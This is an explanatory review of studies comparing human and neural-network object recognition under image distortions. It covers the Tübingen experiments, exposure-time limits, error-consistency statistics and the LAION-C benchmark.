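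Training networks on many distortions at once did not make them robust to a new one. Two further networks, each trained on eight distortions, did well on all eight but got only 11 to 14% right on the one type of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise got more than 70% right, and guessing would get 6.25%.

This part of the work has two weaknesses. The researchers did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, and concluded from informal comparisons that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise. They also added uniform noise to the training of each single-distortion network, which improved some scores, but the improvement may have come from training those networks for twice as long.

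A network can beat people on a distortion because it was trained on it, but its score is then a poor guide to how well it will handle a new one. People coped with most of the distortions in the experiment, even though they had never seen many of them before. A comparison of robustness therefore has to account for what was in the network's training data, which became much harder to know as training sets grew.

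### Giving people and networks the same pictures

In half of the 2018 experiments, people saw photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks saw only the central 224 by 224. The border that only people saw makes up 23% of the picture and might hold an elephant's trunk or the water around a boat. This affected the experiments on pixel noise and the eidolon distortions, where people had some of their largest leads. But the border can't explain the whole gap, because in the other half of the experiments people and networks both saw 224-pixel versions, and people were still well ahead on blur, high-pass filtering and rotation.

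For the 2021 study, the researchers cropped all the older photographs to 224 pixels and moved people closer to the screen, from 123 cm to 107 cm, so that the smaller picture still covered three degrees of visual angle.

The file format also affected the results. The first experiments used JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space. When the researchers repeated the contrast experiment with PNG files, which keep almost everything, the networks did better, and three people who were retested improved by 2.7 percentage points. Changing the files only for the networks would have made the human lead look smaller than it was.

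The other important change in 2021 was to show the same photographs to everyone tested on a distortion. In 2018, each person had received a separate random selection, which made it less likely that an unusual set of pictures would distort the average. But if two people never see the same photograph, nobody can tell whether they find the same ones difficult. Using shared images allowed the researchers to compare people and networks picture by picture, with a measure called error consistency. It also reduced the variety of pictures, but that is a minor problem for comparing accuracy, since the networks see those pictures too.

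### Fifty-two models in 2021

The 2021 study had 17 datasets, 85,120 human trials and 90 observers. The 90 adds up the observers on each dataset, so anyone who took part in several would be counted more than once. Twelve of the datasets repeated the distortions of 2018, with four observers each. The other five consisted of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Before starting, each person passed an eye test and did 320 practice trials on undistorted photographs.

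Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models, chosen to differ in design, training method and amount of training data. These are some of their average scores across all 17 datasets:

| Network | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, large training set | 940 million | 67.7% |
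| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.3 million | 50.1% |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% |

According to Wichmann and Geirhos, two of the 52 models beat the human average. Those must be the top two in the table, so the human average is between 70.8% and 73.3%. The other 50 models, including every standard network trained only on ImageNet, were less accurate than people overall.

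More training data made the largest difference. ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points when its training set was several hundred times larger. Design mattered too, since a version of ViT-L trained only on ImageNet reached 70.6%. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered on purpose to fool it, made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions. Stronger adversarial training increased this effect, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees halved such a network's accuracy.

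The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 datasets, including pixel noise, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon distortions, where people had led clearly in 2018. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict and blur. All five preserve the object's overall shape but remove its fine surface detail or make it misleading. Wichmann and Geirhos note that none of the models came close to people on blur.

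Cue conflict differs from the others in this group because its right answer is a convention. When shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, people nearly always answer "cat", while standard networks tend to answer "elephant". People are more accurate only if "cat" counts as the right answer. The result is therefore good evidence that people and networks use different features, but weaker evidence that people are more robust.

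The researchers also excluded from the averages the easiest level of each distortion and every level at which people scored below 20%. Only three of the eight levels of one eidolon distortion remained. The 20% cutoff makes sense for comparing errors, because people's pattern of errors carries no information when they are only guessing. But it favours people in comparisons of accuracy, because a network that can still recognise objects at those harder levels gets no credit for it.

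Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast images, but probably no eidolon or cue-conflict images. Given the 2018 result, some of the progress may come from training on similar images. *LAION-C* is a later attempt to find distortions that are not in such models' training data.

### What the 200 ms limit is for

The networks in both studies were feedforward, meaning that signals pass through their layers once, from input to output. The short exposure and the mask limited feedback in the brain, so one glance by a person could be compared with one pass through a network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wrote in the 2021 abstract that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance". They acknowledged that people might do better with more time but did not test this.

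The limit on viewing time isolates feedforward vision only roughly. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that processing in the brain runs mainly forward for about the first 80 ms, before feedback begins. A person who sees a picture for 200 ms before the mask appears has therefore probably had some help from feedback.

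It is also doubtful that fairness requires the time limit. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any network with feedback that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward network that computes the same thing. By that argument, a feedforward network could in principle do what people do in two seconds. The better justification for the limit is that the researchers wanted to study rapid recognition in a single glance. Their results are about that ability, and the claim that models beat people on 12 datasets should also be limited to it.

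### How much more time would help

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see a photograph to recognise it. They used 4,771 undistorted images of household objects, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of pictures that people took in their own homes. Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask, and people then chose among 50 categories with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each exposure time. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest exposure at which most viewers chose the right category.

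Networks did worse on the images that people needed longer to recognise. ResNet-50 identified 94.4% of the ImageNet photographs that people recognised in 17 ms, but only 64.7% of those that most people missed at 250 ms and recognised at 10 seconds. On ObjectNet, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 27.0%. The accuracy of one of the largest CLIP models fell from 96.6% to 70.1%. In a smaller laboratory test with twelve people, those given 10 seconds were nearly always right, even on the hardest images.

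An exposure limit can reverse the ranking of people and networks. On the hardest ImageNet group, ResNet-50 scored 64.7%, while by definition fewer than half of the people recognised each image at 250 ms. The network would therefore rank ahead of people at that exposure, but far behind them if they had 10 seconds. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because with only seven people per exposure, some images will have ended up in the hardest group by chance. Hard images are also rare. Mayo and colleagues estimate that nearly 90% of the score on current benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people, so the limit would change the average on ordinary photographs much less.

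They did not add distortions, but many of their hard images had poor lighting or partly hidden objects, and some were blurred. Their results make it likely that people in the Tübingen studies would have done better with a longer look at each image, but do not show how much better.

Ollikka and colleagues tested more directly whether the exposure limit hides a gap. They showed 24 students computer-generated objects, either upright or in unusual poses. Half of the students saw each object for 40 ms and half for 150 ms. A mask followed, and the students then chose between two names. Everyone later saw the same pictures again with no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

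| Accuracy | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Viewing time made little difference for upright objects. For unusual poses, people were about level with the networks at 40 ms, 21 points ahead at 150 ms and 32 points ahead with no limit. Results for upright objects therefore can't be used to estimate how much a time limit lowers people's performance on unusual poses.

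The choice of pictures was biased against the networks, because nearly half of the unusual poses were ones that Noisy Student had got wrong, and other networks tend to fail on the same images. Ollikka and colleagues left Noisy Student out of the comparison and also reported results for the poses it had got right. On those, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people without a time limit were still almost perfect. Having seen each picture once before may have helped people slightly in the untimed test, but the researchers expected this effect to be negligible because that test was so easy.

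### Models that reason before they answer

The original case for 200 ms was based on a model that processes each picture once and then stops. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering runs its network again for every piece of text it produces, and can reconsider its first impression. Comparing it with people who saw each picture for only 200 ms before a mask gives the model a chance to reconsider that the protocol was designed to remove from people.

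Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a person who couldn't identify a rotated stretcher might reconsider after seeing the options "stretcher" and "matchstick". A standard classifier can't do this, because it scores a fixed list of classes without knowing which two are the options. Models that take both pictures and text receive the options along with the picture. In the same test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model of this kind, got 97.7% of the unusual poses right, close to people without a time limit. But GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3 Opus only 45.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so receiving the options does not guarantee high accuracy. The researchers note that the models may also have learned from different kinds of images.

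The 200 ms limit is still reasonable for comparing a feedforward network with a single human glance. For a model that reasons, the natural human baseline is people who can see the options and look at the image for as long as they like. To measure how each benefits from extra time, an experimenter could test people at several exposure times and the model with several limits on its reasoning. The two scales would have no common unit. Mayo and colleagues doubt that even the number of steps in a network with feedback is the right counterpart to viewing time, and written reasoning is even less comparable. But the experimenter could still check whether the model outperforms people at every exposure time or only at short ones.

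## Whether people and models fail on the same images

If a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 distorted photographs, they may fail on the same 20 or on entirely different ones. In the latter case, the network misses objects that the person recognises, even though their scores are equal.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure that separates these cases, called error consistency. It measures how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is that of Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

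κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share that two observers with accuracies a and b would agree on if their errors were independent, which is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For two observers who are each 80% correct, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. If they agree on 76 of 100 images, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. They both fail on 8 images, compared with the 4 expected by chance, and each fails alone on another 12. Kappa would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same images and 0 if their failures overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

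Raw agreement can be misleading when both observers are accurate. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that two observers who are each 95% correct agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same image. In that case, their kappa would be slightly below zero.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose one observer copies the other's result on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, which is a quarter in the example above.

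The observed agreement compares results image by image, so every observer has to see the same images, as they did in the Tübingen experiments of 2021 but not in those of 2018. The order of the images should vary from person to person, because otherwise tiredness could make people fail on the same late images and raise kappa even if those images were no harder than the rest.

Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If one observer calls a cat a dog and another calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. Two observers can also have a high kappa and still work in different ways, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods.

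### People, networks and the limit set by accuracy

The 2020 study used answers from ten people who had seen 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes for 200 ms each. Geirhos and colleagues compared these people with sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet and with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections. CORnet-S had the leading score on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain. These are some of the results on the cue-conflict images:

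| Pair of observers | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S failed on nearly the same images as an ordinary network and agreed with people no better than AlexNet, a design from 2012.

Kappa can't be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy, because observers with accuracies a and b can agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of the images. If the shape counts as the right answer, people averaged 78% on the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 scored 18%. Their kappa could therefore be at most about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that. On the edge drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, which limits kappa to about 0.05. The low kappas mostly reflect how much more often the networks failed, which was already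 clear from accuracy.

The silhouettes were a fairer test because people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%, so a kappa of up to about 0.56 was possible. On these images, networks that did better on ImageNet also agreed more with people. The high agreement between networks is stronger evidence because their accuracies were similar.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues calculated error consistency for 52 models on 17 datasets. CLIP agreed with people the most, with an average kappa of 0.281. Kappa between people was about 0.39, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as the human ceiling. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had a kappa with people of only 0.169, about the same as AlexNet's 0.165. Accuracy limits kappa here too, because Noisy Student recognised many images that people missed.

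More accurate models agreed more with people on the five datasets where people were still more accurate than the models, but not on the other twelve. The result on the five is partly an artifact of kappa, the measure of agreement, because its maximum possible value rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks agree with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training images. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but the same training set, and only 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. On silhouettes, however, its kappa was 0.71 with VGG-16 and 0.67 with the other ResNet-50, so a shared training set can't explain all of the agreement.

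### How uncertain the figures are

Researchers had often published kappa without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping, which uses the existing data to simulate repeated experiments:

1. From the N images in the experiment, draw N at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each image keeps the results of both observers.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set.
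3. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

In the 2021 study, the researchers calculated a model's kappa with each person at each distortion strength, then averaged over people, over strengths and finally over datasets to get the model's score. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which gave them 10,000 possible scores for every model and 10,000 possible rankings.

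They also simulated pairs of equally accurate observers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and models in the 2021 study. Many conditions in that study had only 160 images. When observers were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the intervals were wider and the estimates tended to be too low. An observer who makes no mistakes has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some, however similar they are.

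In the ranking of 52 models, every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. The broad order was more stable. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. A model near the top probably agrees with people more than one near the bottom, but a difference of a few places means little.

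Brain-Score uses the same human data. CLIP stayed first there, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. The intervals there are rougher because Brain-Score had not stored the models' individual answers. Klein and colleagues had to simulate the answers with their copying model and assume each model's accuracy.

The gap between people and models persisted under the bootstrap because the final score pools 17 datasets, which cancels much of the random error. The gap is also large compared with the differences between models. The next model after CLIP had a kappa of 0.252, well below the human 0.39. But the bootstrap accounts only for chance variation in the images. It does not correct for accuracy, and Klein and colleagues note that pairs of people should have a higher kappa anyway because their accuracies are closer. It also does not show how much the result would change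 with different people, and most of the distortion datasets had only four participants.

For a usable estimate, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so 1,000 trials would narrow it from 0.2 to about 0.13. The cue-conflict experiment met this standard with 1,280 trials per person, but the edge drawing and silhouette experiments had only 160 each. Most people in the distortion experiments also did more than 1,000 trials, but these were split across several distortion strengths, each with a separate kappa.

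Ideally, according to Klein and colleagues, people would get half of the images right, because kappa then equals the share of copied results regardless of the model's accuracy. They target 75% as a compromise that also keeps people motivated.

### Agreement on harder images

Xu and colleagues used the 2021 human data to ask whether agreement changes as images get harder for people. They sorted the conditions into four groups by their measure of human difficulty and compared models with people on the three easiest groups. Besides kappa, they measured how often two observers chose the same wrong category when both were wrong. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

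On moderately hard images, convolutional networks (the older standard design) and models trained on pictures with text agreed with people more than vision transformers did. On harder images, the transformers agreed with people about as much as the picture-and-text models did, and the convolutional networks agreed less. A ranking that averages over all distortion strengths hides this reversal. In both groups of images, people agreed with each other far more than any model agreed with them.

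On moderately hard images, people often made the same wrong choice, which suggests that something in the picture misled them. Their wrong answers had less in common on harder images, so an experimenter should not expect a model to match any one person's errors there.

Convolutional networks had a kappa with people close to zero under strong blur and noise, but this result is harder to interpret because a difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. A network that is right 10% of the time can't have a kappa above 0.2 with a person who is right half the time. Xu and colleagues matched the conditions by how hard they were for people, which does not make people and models equally accurate.

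Blurring the images before a network sees them can also raise agreement. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images given to a large CLIP model, and its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37, although the people it was compared with had seen the unblurred images. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels raised the model's kappa to 0.35. This may explain the kappa of 0.31 that an earlier study reported for Imagen, an image generator that researchers had used as a classifier, because Imagen shrinks its input to the same size. The earlier study had suggested that learning to generate images makes a model's errors more human, but the CLIP model's kappa rose without such training.

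They suggest that blurring removes fine detail that people can't use in a 200 ms glance. They calculate that blurring halved the remaining gap between models and people, which implies a human ceiling somewhat above 0.39. They chose the best blur strength using the same images, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The human ceiling probably depends on viewing time. In the picture-question experiments by Kang and colleagues, the kappa between one person and the majority of the others was 0.37 after an 80 ms glimpse and 0.63 when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Models that process the picture and the question separately tended to fail on the same items as people who had only glimpsed the picture, while models that process both together shared more errors, on average, with people who had unlimited viewing time.

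### The direction of confusions

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) studied which categories people and networks mistake for which. This analysis doesn't require everyone to see the same images, so it could use the human data from 2018. For each of the 120 pairs of categories, it compared how often an observer mistook the first for the second with how often the reverse happened.

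| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with more confusion in one direction | 71% | 54% |
| Average difference in those pairs | 4.2 points | 14.1 points |

People made many slightly lopsided confusions between categories, while networks made fewer but much more lopsided ones, such as ResNet-152's tendency to answer "bottle" for noisy images. The category most often chosen by mistake also changed more between distortions for networks than for people.

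The difference in strength is more convincing than the number of lopsided pairs. Every person's average was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while ordinary networks and those trained on distorted images averaged 12 to 15. The number of pairs is harder to interpret because Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as lopsided if it showed any difference at all, so a few stray guesses can raise the count.

Training a network on one distortion reduced the average difference to 3.0 points, and training on several kinds of noise reduced it to 2.5, both below the human figure. But these networks had lopsided confusions in only 50% and 58% of pairs, respectively. In the 2021 data, CLIP and the other models ranked most human-like on error consistency (kappa) also had lopsided confusions in only about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people.

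*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) estimated how much information each observer's answers carry about the true category, and how that amount falls as more error is allowed. The curve was smooth for people and more abrupt for most of the 18 models. CLIP's curve was more abrupt than people's even though its accuracy was not significantly different. Vision transformers as a group did not differ from people in how abrupt their curves were. The curves come from a mathematical model fitted to the observers' category confusions, so they are only indirect evidence of how suddenly a network fails as a distortion gets stronger.

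### Checking a model and foreseeing its failures

When a person checks a model's answers, it helps if the two fail on different images. Suppose both are right 80% of the time, they judge each image separately, and someone looks again whenever they disagree. Errors can go unnoticed on images where both are wrong, which are 4 in every 100 at a kappa of 0, 8 at 0.25, and 20 at 1. Fewer will go unnoticed if the two give different wrong answers. The second look also has to settle who is right, and at a kappa of 0.25 it is needed for about a quarter of the images.

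A model is a poor check on a similar model because the two fail on many of the same images. Two networks that are each 80% correct and have a kappa of 0.7, about the figure for CORnet-S and ResNet-50, would each fail on 20 of every 100 images and share about 15 of those failures. Running the same model twice has the same weakness. In a task where models had to click on targets, *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that a second run repeated 64 to 83% of a model's errors. Different models can catch more of each other's errors. Of 518 questions that people in the study by Kang and colleagues answered correctly with unlimited viewing time, only two were missed by nine or more of the eleven strongest models that process the picture and question together.

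But the differences that help a checker also make it harder to know in advance when to trust a model. People expect a model to struggle with the images they find hard themselves. If both are 80% correct and kappa is 0.25, the model fails on 40% of the images the person gets wrong and 15% of those the person gets right. Out of 100 images, the model would fail on 20, and the person would have no warning from the images for 12 of them. At a kappa of 0, the model fails equally often on both kinds of image, so people can't predict its failures from which images they find hard.

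Someone who has used a model for long enough could instead learn its typical errors, such as answering "bottle" for very noisy images. But a network's most common wrong answer tends to change with the type of distortion, so what a user learns from noisy images may not help with blurred ones.

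## LAION-C: distortions chosen to be new to the models

In 2018, the Tübingen researchers could control whether a network had trained on noise or blur, but nobody can do that for a network already trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. *LAION-C*, the 2025 benchmark with nineteen student observers, was designed to avoid this problem by using distortions so artificial that they should hardly occur on the web. The average person scored 47.0% on it and the best network scored 67.5%.

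### Why blur and noise stopped being a test

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, and for years it was the standard test of robustness to distortions. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as pixelation to ImageNet photographs, at five strengths. Clean ImageNet photographs contain few of these distortions, so a good score meant that a network trained on them could handle unfamiliar images.

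The LAION-C researchers searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images for training large models, for the distortions in ImageNet-C and easily found examples. A network trained on such a collection might do well on ImageNet-C because it generalises or because it saw similar distortions in training, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Training on a distortion can make a very large difference, as the 2018 training experiments showed.

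The same doubt applies to the comparison with people, because nobody has measured how much prior exposure people or models have had to blurred photographs. Using a distortion that is new to both removes most of the difference in exposure.

### Six artificial distortions

The researchers tested a larger pool of distortions on current models, which performed well on the simpler ones. They kept six that were hard enough for models and varied in difficulty for people.

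| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of matching colour replace square tiles | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments replace the picture | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitched | Blocks slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 blocks | 20 blocks |
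| Luminance checkerboard | Squares in a 14 × 14 grid change in brightness | By 50 steps out of 255 | By 150 to 255 steps |
| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs, 16 pixels wide, cover the picture | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |

The shapes and stickers hide more than 60% of the object at the weakest level and more than 90% at the strongest. The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and show 16 broad categories, such as fish, chair and musical instrument. The researchers removed pictures that fitted two categories, which avoids most of the labelling problems described earlier. The benchmark has 131,040 images, made by applying six distortions at five levels to 273 photographs per category.

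The researchers tuned the levels so that accuracy falls gradually from nearly perfect to chance. At the strongest level of each distortion, either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, had to be at chance. The benchmark averages all five levels, so where people reach chance first, the hardest images add almost nothing to the human score but can still add to a strong network's. Unlike the 2021 study, LAION-C keeps the levels at which people do little better than guessing, which favours whichever side stays above chance at stronger distortions.

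### How new the distortions are

To estimate how far LAION-C is from web images, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much two collections of images differ. A network, here a version of CLIP, turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe how the features vary together, then

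FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The distance is zero when the averages and covariances match. Between LAION's images and ImageNet-C it was about 40, and between LAION's images and LAION-C about 70.

So LAION-C images are less like typical web images than ImageNet-C images are. But the distance compares whole collections, so a few thousand photomosaics among 400 million pictures would barely change it. It is also the distance from LAION, while the two networks with the highest scores were first trained on other collections, of 30 and 38 million images.

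The researchers also argue that LAION-C must be newer to the models because the models do worse on it. This alone is weak evidence, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the picture. Their fine-tuning test deals with that objection. They took ViT-H, a large vision transformer first trained on two billion LAION images, and trained it further on 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the six distortions applied.

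| Accuracy of ViT-H (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Further training raised ViT-H's average accuracy from 57% to 88%. The pictures had therefore kept most of the information needed to classify them, but ViT-H had been unable to use it before. The gain was more than 40 points on vertical lines and stickers but under 10 on the luminance checkerboard, which ViT-H could already handle.

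In the same test, exposure to similar images alone raised the score by thirty points, so a future model that scores 85% might be very robust or might have trained on such images. The researchers ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the images and the code are public. *Back to Source* (2026), a study of models that adjust themselves to new data while in use, has already applied the code to other image collections. As such images spread, a high score from a model with undisclosed training data will become harder to interpret.

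### Nineteen people, about six per distortion

The human experiment mostly followed the earlier Tübingen protocol, but people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds, and then had two seconds to click. The longer exposure gave them time to look at several parts of a picture, which removes much of the concern that a brief glance understates what people can do.

The warm-up used different distortions so that people couldn't practice on the ones being tested. In the main experiment, each of the nineteen people saw 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another, for a total of 11,400 trials. People may have got used to a distortion over 300 pictures, whereas the networks did not learn from one picture to the next.

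The two-distortion design also left only about six observers per distortion. The scores below are averages over the five levels. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score of the 16 vision networks for which the researchers list full results.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best network on that distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
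| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

The researchers conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, and they call this a paradigm shift. Averaged across all six distortions, EVA-G was 20.5 points ahead of the average person, far more than chance variation in the trials could explain.

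### The best of a few people and the best of many models

The human score of 55.2% is the average of the best person's score on each distortion. Since each person saw only two distortions, it combines scores from at least three people. The equivalent figure for networks is 70.5%, which combines scores from three networks. EVA-G's 67.5% is the score of one network on the whole test.

The best score among six people is also partly luck. With 300 trials, a person's score on a distortion has a standard error of two to three points, so the luckiest of six equally able people would score roughly three points above the average. The gaps between the best and the average person ranged from 6 to 12 points, so some of the students really were better than others.

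But the best of six people will probably score lower than the best of a larger group. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the best of six should be about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, and the best of sixteen about 1.77. With sixteen people, the same as the number of networks, the best person would average about 67% on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched, compared with 63% for the best network on each. On the other three distortions, the best person would average about 50%, compared with 78% for the best networks. These rough estimates, based on very few people, suggest that a larger group could have changed the result on the first three distortions but was unlikely to change it on the other three.

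Whether to compare averages or best scores depends on the purpose of the comparison. The 16 networks average 41.1%, below the average person, but they include older ones, such as a ResNet-50 that scored 19.9%. The researchers left averages out of their main comparison for that reason. Someone choosing a system to use would pick the best network and copy it as often as needed, but the best student can't be copied, so the right comparison for that purpose is EVA-G against the average person. The best person's score is more relevant to claims about the limits of human vision, though six students are too few to establish those limits.

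### How the choice of distortions decides the result

Nearly all of EVA-G's overall lead over the average person comes from three distortions. On the luminance checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers, EVA-G scored 77.2% and the average person 38.8%. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched, EVA-G scored 57.7% and the average person 55.1%.

If the benchmark had included only the mosaic and glitched distortions, the average person would have beaten EVA-G by about a point. EVA-G scored 6.3 points below the best people on the three distortions that break up the picture and 30.7 points above them on the three that cover it or change its lighting. If the benchmark had included five distortions of the first kind for every one of the second, EVA-G and the best people would have roughly tied.

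The researchers don't seem to have chosen the distortions to favour networks. They included geometric shapes to test whether an observer can see a partly hidden object as a whole, which even infants can do. They included the checkerboard to test adaptation to local lighting, which they describe as an essential ability of human vision. People still trailed EVA-G by more than 40 points on both. The checkerboard may give networks an advantage because they receive the exact brightness of every pixel, and can use small differences within a nearly white square that a person may not notice next to a nearly black one.

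Other test designs lead to the opposite conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) kept only questions that people can solve and aimed for ones that models find hard. The best of eight models reached 65.6% with three attempts at each question. This result reveals weaknesses in the models but can't establish that people see better in general. *R-Bench* (Li, 2024) used realistic distortions to test models that take both pictures and text, and reported a significant robustness gap compared with human vision. GPT-4o, a model from the same period, scored 54.1% on LAION-C, seven points above the average person.

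No list of distortions is neutral, because there is no agreed population of distortions to sample from. A test for a particular use could include the distortions that occur in that use. For a general claim about robustness, the scores on each distortion are more informative than their average.

### Background cues and practice with hidden objects

When more than 90% of an object is hidden, a network may have to rely on what surrounds it. Many fish photographs show water, and with only 16 possible answers, a patch of blue narrows the choice a lot. The researchers call this a shortcut and think it probably explains how some vision transformers beat people on stickers, but they did not test it directly. One test would be to remove the object completely, leave the same scraps of background, and see whether the network still gives the right answer.

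People also use the background to recognise objects, and those in the experiment saw the same scraps of it as the networks, so using it is not always a fault. But a network that recognises boats by the water around them can fail on a boat in a car park. The LAION-C score can't show how often this would happen, because nearly all boats in the test may be on water.

The researchers suggest that some networks also do well with hidden objects because they learn by masked image modelling, in which the training procedure hides parts of each picture and the network has to fill them in. Such a network is trained on incomplete pictures even if none of its training images contain stickers. The sticker scores fit this explanation well. Of the sixteen networks listed, the four trained this way (two EVA models and two BEiT-v2 models) scored between 34.6% and 53.4%, and none of the others scored above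 24.6%. On geometric shapes, however, the two BEiT-v2 models scored below 12%, the lowest of all, so training with hidden patches evidently doesn't help with every kind of covering. A search of the training images can also miss relevant exposure, because the training procedure itself can create it.

People and networks also failed on different pictures, with an error consistency (kappa) of at most about 0.45. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks use different strategies. But only one person saw each picture, so we can't calculate kappa between people on LAION-C to see how high it could have been.

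### Models that take both pictures and text

The researchers tested only two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Gemini scored 50.2%, and both models beat the average person overall, but neither reached the combined best-person figure of 55.2%. Both beat the best person on the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers, though by less than three points on stickers. Both did worse than the average person on mosaic and glitched. When they failed on stickers, they had often named something shown on a sticker. The instructions told them to reply with a single word, so they could not write out their reasoning first.

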